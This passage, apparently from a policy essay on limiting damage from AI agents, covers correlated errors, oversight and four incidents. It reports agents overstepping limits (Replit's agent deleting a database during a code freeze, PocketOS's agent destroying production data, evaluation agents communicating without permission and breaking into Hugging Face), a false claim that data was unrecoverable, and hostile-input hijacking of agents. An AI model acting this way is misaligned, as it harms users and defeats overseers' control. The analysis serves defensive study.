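Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose loan-approval chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. If every chatbot fails at once, the employees cannot cope and lending stops. Shavit and colleagues also warn that people's expertise may fade once agents take over a task entirely. This harm is harder to fit into the argument because no particular action by the agent causes it, so there is no moment at which someone should have stopped it. Staff become less able to notice and repair the next fault, so intervening takes longer even though nobody has changed a setting.

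*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduling regular practice without the machine. For example, the retailer could have employees settle some complaints unaided each week. That seems sensible, but it is a separate safeguard. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish a sudden disaster from a gradual loss of human influence, which can come from extensive delegation without any decisive incident. A limit based on how quickly people can stop an agent does little to prevent this gradual loss. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use speed as the only test of autonomy, but speed can still be one of several tests.

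A second complaint, that speed matters less than severity, is true but compatible with the argument for limiting the damage an agent can do before it stops, since that damage depends on both. An agent that sorts spam can make thousands of mistakes a minute without much consequence, while an agent that recommends equipment for an oil well might take a week to make one ruinous choice. Scharre makes the same distinction with a toaster and a self-driving car, which differ in how much harm a failure can do even if it lasts equally long in both.

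But in the formula, a 1% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000. For a retailer with $50,000 in the bank, the first risk is worse because losing $1 million would end the business. For harms such as deaths or bankruptcy, the retailer needs a limit on the worst case as well as the average, and there may be no response time short enough to make an unsupervised action acceptable.

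*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also considers whether an independent check exists and whether an adversary can shape what the machine sees. Under the paper's rules, an action qualifies for full autonomy only if its inputs are hard for an adversary to manipulate. Even if staff could halt the refund agent within seconds, it would fail this condition because customers write the complaints and some of them are trying to steal.

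In some jobs, waiting for a person is more dangerous than acting without one. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they entered. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells defences against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound urgent, but even the average leaves little time to find an analyst, explain the situation and get approval. In the Harvard International Review interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre gives the more extreme example of systems on some military vehicles that intercept incoming rockets. A person who had to see the rocket, decide and press a button would be too late.

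The best reply is to have a person decide earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions the machine may take at full speed, and that these be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. A defensive agent might immediately block a suspicious internet address, with the block expiring by itself. It could disconnect an important server without asking only if the organisation had tested a way to restore it automatically. The machine must wait for approval before taking any other action, even an urgent one.

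Acting first and reversing mistakes later works well for blocking a network address, but less well for intercepting a rocket, since nobody can recall an interceptor after launch. The case for autonomy there is that missing the rocket would be worse than launching by mistake. *One does not simply defend agentically*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that a criminal doesn't mind crashing the victim's network, while the defender has to keep it running.

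So the retailer has to count the cost of delay as well as the cost of error. Suppose a thief who takes over a customer's account can spend $500 before a reviewer responds. If the agent freezes the account at once and is wrong, the customer can't shop for an hour, which costs the retailer perhaps $10 in goodwill. The freeze is worthwhile if more than about one suspicion in 50 is correct. The same calculation may favour keeping a malfunctioning agent running. Shavit and colleagues note that shutting one down could do more harm than good if it is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

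Human workers make mistakes too. If the agent makes fewer than they do, restricting its autonomy might increase the total number of errors. Putting a person in charge of the agent doesn't guarantee fewer errors either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that human error can add to an AI system's errors, and that people tend to trust such systems too much.

But the average error rate leaves out how the errors are distributed. Suppose the retailer's employees wrongly pay 2% of refunds and the agent only 1%. The agent then saves $192 over a day of 480 refunds. One uncapped fault like the one described earlier, which pays out $28,800, cancels 150 days of those savings. With the evenly spaced cap, the same fault cancels less than 13 days of savings. An employee who misunderstands the refund policy can do only limited damage at one refund a minute, and a colleague may well understand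 it correctly, but identical copies of an agent are likely to share the same flaw. Scharre therefore recommends adding up the potential damage from every copy in operation, which for ten uncapped refund agents would be $288,000.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much supervision an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the READY evaluation, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. But to reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

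Given the comparison with human workers, we shouldn't presume that the check must be a person. If software can stop the refund agent after ten suspicious payments, and a tired employee would take half an hour to do so, the retailer should use the software. Employees should have spending limits for the same reason agents should, and many already have them.

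## What decides how fast an agent's mistakes spread?

Suppose the refund agent wrongly concludes that late parcels qualify for a full refund. The mistake could cost the retailer $40 or $28,800, depending largely on how the retailer has set the agent up. The cost depends on how fast the agent acts, how many agents share the mistake, what they can change, whether anyone can undo it, what other systems do with the result, how visible the mistake is, and whether someone is deliberately causing it. The retailer can at least roughly measure each of these before anything goes wrong.

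### How fast the agent acts

The refund agent normally pays about one refund a minute, because it spends most of that minute reading the complaint and looking up the order. A fault can remove this delay. If the payment tool reports a failure when the payment went through, the agent may retry every three seconds and pay 20 wrong refunds a minute.

The retailer should therefore measure the fastest rate at which its software lets the agent issue refunds, as well as the average rate. It could run the agent in a test copy of the system with a full queue and a broken payment tool, then count the refunds issued and their total dollar value.

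### How many agents fail together

Ten agents can pay ten times as many wrong refunds as one, but only if they go wrong at the same time. Suppose each has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, at least one agent fails on about one day in ten, and all ten almost never fail together. If the agents share every flaw, the average loss is the same, but it all falls on one day in 100, when all ten agents pay wrong refunds.

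Copies of one model are closer to the second case. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave copies of a small open model questions that invite common misconceptions. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. The researchers estimate how many independent forecasters a group of copies is worth:

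independent forecasters = copies ÷ (1 + (copies − 1) × correlation)

Ten copies are therefore worth 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.37. Adding more hardly helps, because at this correlation the formula never exceeds 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. In the experiment, the result stayed almost flat from 5 copies to 40.

Using models from different companies helps, but probably less than the retailer would hope. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4 between different small models, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

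Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company. These studies used quizzes, forecasts and simulated trades rather than refunds, so their exact figures may not apply to the retailer, but it still shouldn't assume that a second supplier provides an independent check.

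One explanation is that the same cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard cases. A recent replication with 48 programs, written by five coding agents using 23 models, also found substantial shared failure.

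Agents can also fail together because they read the same wrong information. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested teams of agents on questions that require facts from several documents. The tests covered three models and six ways of organising a team, such as voting, debating or passing work from one agent to the next. An error in the input that all the agents received cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when the error was in only one agent's input.

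The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the error. For the retailer, this suggests that the refund policy, which every agent reads, needs much more careful checking than any single complaint.

The retailer could measure how alike its agents are by running each of several hundred old complaints ten times and counting how many the agent gets wrong every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar test, in which a GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only 36% every time. It failed the remaining 22% or so on all ten attempts. Another copy might solve some of the tasks with mixed results, but probably not the ones the agent always failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends also comparing the actions an agent takes on each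 run, since different routes to the same answer can fail in different ways.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat a shared AI model as a common shock, like a recession that hits every borrower at once. Adding more agents spreads out individual errors but never removes the part of the risk that comes from the shared model. Their numbers are illustrative, so the result shows why diversification has a limit, but not where it is.

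### What the agent can change

Speed and numbers matter only for actions the agent can take. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, distinguishes reading from writing, and sealed test environments from an organisation's internal systems and outside services. The number of records the agent can reach also matters. If its editing tool opens only the record of the customer who complained, each mistake spoils one record. With a tool that accepts any database command, even a slow agent could overwrite 50,000 addresses in a single call.

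An agent told to be careful still has the same permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) give a hypothetical example in their May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. An agent that installs security updates can write to any file on a company's devices. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs, because its permissions allow it.

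The retailer can list every tool and account the agent uses, and write down the largest change that one call could make. This information should come from the settings of the payment system and database, since the agent's instructions describe only what it is supposed to do. Comparing the list with the last 90 days of activity would show which permissions the agent has not used, and removing those would make it little less useful. An agent that works through a web browser is harder to assess, because it can do almost anything a person with the same login could do.

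### What staff can undo, and for how long

Many actions are reversible only for a limited time. The retailer may be able to cancel a refund until its payment provider sends that evening's batch to the banks. After that, the retailer has to ask the customer for the money back. Staff can correct an address until the courier collects the parcel. A customer who receives an email promising a refund may buy a replacement elsewhere within minutes, and correcting the retailer's records won't reverse that purchase.

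Backups also have limited value, because restoring one erases correct work along with the errors. Suppose the agent corrupts some customer records at 3 p.m. and the last backup ran at midnight. Restoring that backup would erase 15 hours of correct work, or about 900 records at 60 an hour. If the retailer instead logs the old and new value of every field the agent changes, staff can reverse only the bad edits.

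The best way to measure reversibility is to practise undoing mistakes. Staff could corrupt 100 records in a test copy of the database and time the repair. For refunds, the retailer could work out what share of past overpayments it recovered after an hour, a day and a week. If nobody has ever restored a backup, it's sensible to plan as if it didn't exist.

### What other systems do with the result

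Suppose the refund agent wrongly marks a parcel as lost. The stock system writes off the item and orders another, the claims system bills the courier, and a second agent reads the customer's record and offers a discount as an apology. Switching off the refund agent doesn't stop these three further mistakes, because other systems are now making them.

Engineers call this kind of dependence coupling. Coupling is tight when one system acts on another's output immediately and without checking it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents are prone to tight coupling because a model typically accepts a strange result and builds on it, while a human colleague might question it.

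The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "structural risk" to mean dangers that come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In their hypothetical scenario, a small flaw causes a group of agents to keep revising their plans and handing each other vague tasks. The extra traffic strains the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which spreads false information and exposes sensitive data. The agencies don't estimate how likely this is, but the scenario shows how a fault can make agents act more often, create new errors and open a security hole without anyone making a large mistake.

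Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false statement as if it were an infection. In each round, an agent that reads the statement has some chance of adopting it, and an agent that already believes it has some chance of dropping it. If every agent reads the same number of others, a rare error initially grows when:

chance of adoption × number of agents read > chance of correction

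When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to a decentralised team, the chance of adoption was 37% per round and the chance of correction was 2.5%. At those rates, the number of agents holding an error would at first grow by about a third per round, even if each agent read only one other. In the fitted results for four team structures, the error eventually reached between 82% and 100% of agents. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so this is evidence about how errors spread, but not about how often they arise.

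*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming results from 500 chains in which up to three models revised an answer in turn. In three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so the later models removed more of these claims than they added. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which suggests that the revisions also removed or damaged some correct information.

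*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. Its measure of how far errors grew along the way was 17.2 for agents that worked separately, 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator, and 1 for a single agent. These figures are weaker evidence for central checking than they appear, because the measure estimates extra work from coordination failures, and the teams' final error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between teams, the measure had no statistically significant relationship with performance.

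These results are compatible if the spread of an error depends on whether the other agents have their own evidence. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, an error in one agent's input did little damage, perhaps because the others could still see the correct information. An agent that reads only "parcel lost" in a customer's record has no other evidence to check that against.

Even outside evidence doesn't always stop a mistake from spreading. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a public experiment in which an agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, looking for the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The agents came from several companies,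 so mixing models didn't prevent the problem.

The retailer could add a second agent to check the first one's decisions. How much this helps depends on how accurate the checker is and how often both agents make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the share of false claims that both accept, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts and r is the correlation between their errors:

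both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the refund agent accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one of their methods, 2.9% get through. A checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 2.2%. But a checker from the same family that accepts only 3% of false claims reduces it slightly more, to 2.1%. This fits their results for 15 open models, where choosing a different family made little consistent difference. The retailer should therefore care more about how accurate the checker is than about who made it.

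To measure coupling, the retailer could list every system that reads the agent's output, enter a false "parcel lost" in a test copy, and count how many systems act on it within an hour. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass each other fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount, instead of free text. Fixed fields make missing information obvious, but agents would still pass on a wrong amount in the correct field.

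### How visible the mistake is

A wrong refund usually looks like a correct one. The payment succeeds, the agent writes a sensible reason, and the customer receives a polite email. Customers often complain when they get too little money but have less reason to when they get too much. If the retailer relies on complaints to find errors, it will probably notice underpayments much sooner than overpayments.

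The activity log contains evidence of both, but it may be too long for anyone to read. A refund agent that handles 60 complaints an hour, with five tool calls per complaint, produces 2,400 entries in an eight-hour shift. Reading them at ten seconds each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Reading the entries from ten agents takes almost 67 hours.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so malicious behaviour and invented results can go unnoticed. Agents' logs may also be repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to pick out what matters. Some tools act outside the system the organisation monitors, so the log may show that the agent called a tool but not everything the tool did.

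Finding the source of a problem is even harder when several agents work together. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and tried to identify it from the team's behaviour. Checking each agent separately for unusual behaviour identified the right one only 43% of the time, because agents that received bad input also behaved strangely. A method that allowed for these inherited errors identified it 77% of the time. The researchers describe this test as exploratory, but it suggests that people who know something is wrong may still switch off the wrong agent.

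The retailer can measure visibility by planting errors, such as a refund for an order that arrived on time, and recording how long staff take to find them. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of test for human reviewers. The test should include both overpayments and underpayments and run during a normal working day, since errors are easier to find when staff have nothing else to do.

### Hostile input

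A dishonest customer who persuades the refund agent to pay a false claim has used the agent's access to the payment system without having any of their own. Security specialists call an agent in this situation a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues argue that language models are particularly vulnerable to this because they tend to trust the requests they receive.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that manages purchasing. Its employer gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. Hostile input therefore makes errors harder to notice as well as causing them.

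It also makes the agent's normal accuracy a poor guide to its risk. An agent that correctly handles 99% of ordinary complaints may still have a weakness that honest customers rarely trigger but thieves look for. Once a thief finds it, the same approach is likely to work on every copy of the agent, and the thief can repeat it until someone notices.

The retailer could ask a security team to try to get money out of the agent in a test copy of the system, and record the largest sum they get before anyone stops them. It should also list every place where an outsider's words can reach the agent. These include complaints, and may also include delivery notes, attachments and web search results.

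### Why the factors multiply

Nagaraj and Lee calculate the expected harm from an agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action affects. As in the earlier loss formula, the factors multiply, so increases that might each seem acceptable can together cause a much larger loss. Suppose one agent pays one wrong $40 refund a minute for 30 minutes, and the retailer fails to recover 30% of the money, losing $360. If the agent's speed, the number of agents, the average refund, the time before someone stops them and the share the retailer can't recover all double, the loss is 32 times as large, or $11,520.

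Because the factors multiply, reducing any one of them reduces the loss, so the retailer can start with whichever is easiest to reduce. Reducing a factor to zero removes that loss altogether. For example, an agent that can't issue refunds can't overpay anyone, however many copies are running.

The factors also affect each other. A fault that makes the agent act faster fills the log faster, so staff may take longer to understand what is happening. While they investigate, the deadline for cancelling refunds may pass and other systems may act on the bad records. Multiplying figures from an ordinary day can therefore underestimate the loss from a serious fault.

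Permissions can also be more dangerous together than apart, as when the refund agent changes bank details and then issues a refund. The agent could have several other pairs of permissions like this.

| Permission | Combined with | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read every customer's record | Email any address | The agent sends private data to a stranger |
| Read complaints | Save notes that all agents use | One customer's false claim changes how every agent behaves |
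| Create an order | Issue a refund | The agent refunds a purchase that never happened |
| Edit customer records | Delete log entries | Staff can't find out which records to repair |

Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while one with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is easier to start with the outcomes the retailer most wants to avoid, such as leaking its customer list, and work out which permissions each would require. Removing any one of the required permissions prevents that outcome.

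The list also needs updating, because new combinations can appear without anyone changing the refund agent. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation connects an outside scheduling tool to an agent that sorts customer support requests, and gives the tool broad access without reviewing it properly. The agent relies on old permission checks instead of making a new one for each request, and nothing separates it from the agents that handle billing and refunds. An attacker who takes over the scheduling tool can therefore reach the refund system. A proper review of the tool, a new check for each request or a barrier between the agents might have kept the attacker out of the refund system.

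## How fast have real failures unfolded?

Most of the failures described so far are hypothetical, but four real incidents give some idea of how long people take to notice a failure and stop it. The oldest involves ordinary trading software, and the other three involve AI agents. The useful facts about each are when the harm began, when someone first had a sign of it, when they decided to act, when the harm stopped and what they recovered.

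### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent faulty orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

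In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was designed to stop trading once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted, but a change in 2005 had disabled this check, and nobody had retested it.

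Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails identifying the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the missed server began sending orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account almost immediately. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so whoever was watching had to remember it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, which would have passed $2 million in less than a second if they built up at a steady rate.

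Staff then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began sending faulty orders too. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The earlier refund example assumed that staff would take 30 minutes to notice a fault and five to decide what to do. At Knight, people saw the problem at once but spent most of the 45 minutes working out what it was. A better alarm at 9:30 would have saved little unless it came with an instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

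Requiring a person to approve each customer's order wouldn't have helped, because the 212 orders that set off the fault were genuine. The software turned them into millions of further orders, which led to 4 million trades. A person who spent one second approving each trade would have needed 46 days, working nonstop.

An automatic cap would have limited the losses much more. One of Knight's trading groups already had a cap that shut down some of its strategies when their losses passed a limit. Brokers were also legally required to block orders beyond preset limits, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

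Human review could still have prevented the loss if it had come earlier, when there were eight servers to check rather than 4 million trades. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by instructing an agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted the live database of the app he was building. Tom's Hardware reported that the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his explicit permission.

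The public accounts don't give the time of the deletion, so they don't show how long Lemkin took to notice it. He was posting about it by 18 July. The agent told him it couldn't restore the database, and some press coverage repeated this. For example, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* said Lemkin couldn't roll back the changes.

The rollback did work, as Lemkin said in another post dated 18 July, which LatestLY reproduced. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback would reverse database changes. Accounts differ over who deserves credit for recovering the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company interview with Replit's chief executive, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

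An agent's description of the damage it has done is therefore weak evidence. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have spent days rebuilding data he could have restored. After a bad refund, the retailer should ask its payment provider, rather than the agent, whether the payment can still be canceled.

Prior approval probably would have prevented this deletion if software had enforced it. Lemkin had in effect asked for prior approval, but only in his instructions to the agent.

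Separating the test database from the live one would have been even better, because it would have protected the live data even if Lemkin had approved the wrong command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this separation within days, along with improvements to rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's *Data recovery* now also describes how to restore a live database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on one plan.

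### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data.

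Crane contacted Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, within ten minutes, but the data had already been deleted. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

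On Monday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete. The deletion took seconds, but PocketOS's customers had to work without their records for about three days. The earlier loss formula would miss nearly all of this harm because it stops counting when the agent stops. When a business depends on the data, the time to restore it matters as well as the time to intervene.

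*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's account, agrees on the main facts. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but the route the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway also kept separate off-site disaster backups, although the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

The access key had far more power than its job required, and the two accounts disagree about why. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, but conceded that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

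Crane had also given the agent written rules, including one against destructive actions that the user hadn't requested. As with Replit, these were only instructions to the model. A confirmation step in Railway's system would probably have worked if the agent couldn't complete it alone. Crane argues for such a step and suggests sending a text message or an email to a person.

But a key with narrower permissions would have made the deletion impossible, even if no one was paying attention. The 48-hour delay would also have been enough, because Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes and would have had almost two days left to cancel. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions made through the route the agent used.

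That change is a useful delay on one command, but other commands may destroy the same data. In a later post on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad described erasing the contents of a live database while leaving the storage volume in place. Someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or switched on backups.

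### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

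OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give most of the other dates:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff link it to the evaluation but advise that the evaluation need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, another alert leads OpenAI to take an affected service offline.
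- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **11 July:** The break-in at Hugging Face begins.
- **13 July:** The activity at Hugging Face ends.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
- **19 July:** An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads the company to begin stopping the evaluation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and blocks the evaluation from running.
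- **29 July:** OpenAI shuts down the last known version of the main model involved, having shut down most of them by 23 July.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack earlier, to 9 July, when agents entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another company. The agents later used that application in the attack on Hugging Face.

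Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, reports that the intrusion spread over a weekend and that the company detected it "earlier this week" with the help of AI. This suggests the company noticed around Monday 13 July, two days after the break-in began. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came six days later.

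It's less clear what ended the attack. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and they don't know why. The attack might have lasted longer if those runs had continued, so its length isn't a good measure of how quickly anyone responded.

The outside review also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, though they say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't examine how OpenAI responded, so the dates of its alerts and shutdowns come from OpenAI alone.

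More human approval probably wouldn't have prevented this incident. Nobody could have approved the individual actions of 700 agents at a useful speed. More importantly, people had already decided on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, to let the evaluation continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand in early July why the agents' communication mattered. Asking them for another approval would have made little difference without better information.

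Narrowing the agents' stated permissions wouldn't have been enough either, because OpenAI already intended to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. It needed effective barriers and a quicker decision to stop when those barriers failed.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which wasn't running on this evaluation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have paused the evaluation two weeks before the break-in if staff had classed the alert as severe.

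Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. But it can't undo the agents' access to its internal data, so that part of the harm is permanent.

### What the public record leaves out

These incidents are not a representative sample of failures. Two are public because an angry customer posted about them, and another because a regulator investigated a loss large enough to disturb the stock market. On 13 April 2026, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong live storage volume through the same interface. In a support request, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer described the deletion but didn't mention whether an agent was involved. If it was a human error, it shows that people also make this mistake and that far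 fewer of us hear about it when they do.

Near misses are even harder to find. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. The company fixed that system without asking whether others could also send faulty orders. The SEC described this loss only because of the much larger one that followed. Similarly, OpenAI published the alert of 27 June as part of its explanation of the break-in. If the evaluation had ended harmlessly, the company would have had little reason to publish the alert.

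A failure that a spending cap stops after $200 is unlikely to make the news. Public incidents therefore probably make safeguards look less effective than they are, and failures look faster than they usually are, because a database that disappears in nine seconds is more newsworthy than a refund agent that underpays a few customers every day. Four cases can show that certain failures are possible, but not how often agents fail or how long a typical failure lasts.

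Records can also be wrong about the outcome. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, lists "significant data loss". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also reported that months of data were gone. The OECD entry is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced that the data had been recovered. Counts of permanent losses based on early reports will therefore be too high.

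### The timelines compared

Knight had warnings 89 minutes before the main harm began, and OpenAI had them two weeks before. Both had time to intervene but didn't. Lemkin and Crane had no time to intervene, because a single command did the damage. Times in the table are approximate where the sources don't record exact ones.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
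|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | 1 August, 9:30 a.m. | By 18 July | 24 April, afternoon | 11 July |
| First notice | Unread emails from 8:01 a.m.; staff saw the positions at about 9:30 | By 18 July | Within 10 minutes | OpenAI had warnings from late May; Hugging Face noticed on about 13 July |
| Decision to stop | Time not published | Too late to stop | Too late to stop | Hugging Face on about 13 July; OpenAI on 19 July |
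| Actual stop | About 10:15 a.m. | When the deletion finished | After nine seconds | 13 July at Hugging Face; OpenAI shut down the last model version on 29 July |
| Recovery | Lost more than $460 million | Data restored by rollback | Data apparently restored in full after about three days | Machines rebuilt, but access to internal data can't be undone |
| Would more approval have helped? | Not for each order, but a second check of the installation could have | Yes, if software enforced it | Yes, if the agent couldn't approve its own request | Probably not |
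| What would have done more? | A cap that stopped trading automatically | Separate test and live databases | A narrower access key or a delay before deletion | Stronger barriers and a rule to pause after a serious alert |

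## Can a person notice and stop an agent in time?

To stop an agent, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the agent is doing, decide to act and then halt it, and the harm continues until then. Seeing the problem wasn't enough for OpenAI's staff, who had warnings two weeks before their agents broke into Hugging Face, or for Knight's managers, who saw the unwanted shares piling up almost as soon as the market opened.

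In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish monitoring a system from intervening in it. They warn that if an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm but doesn't give them the means to do it, human control is only an illusion.

### Where each step fails

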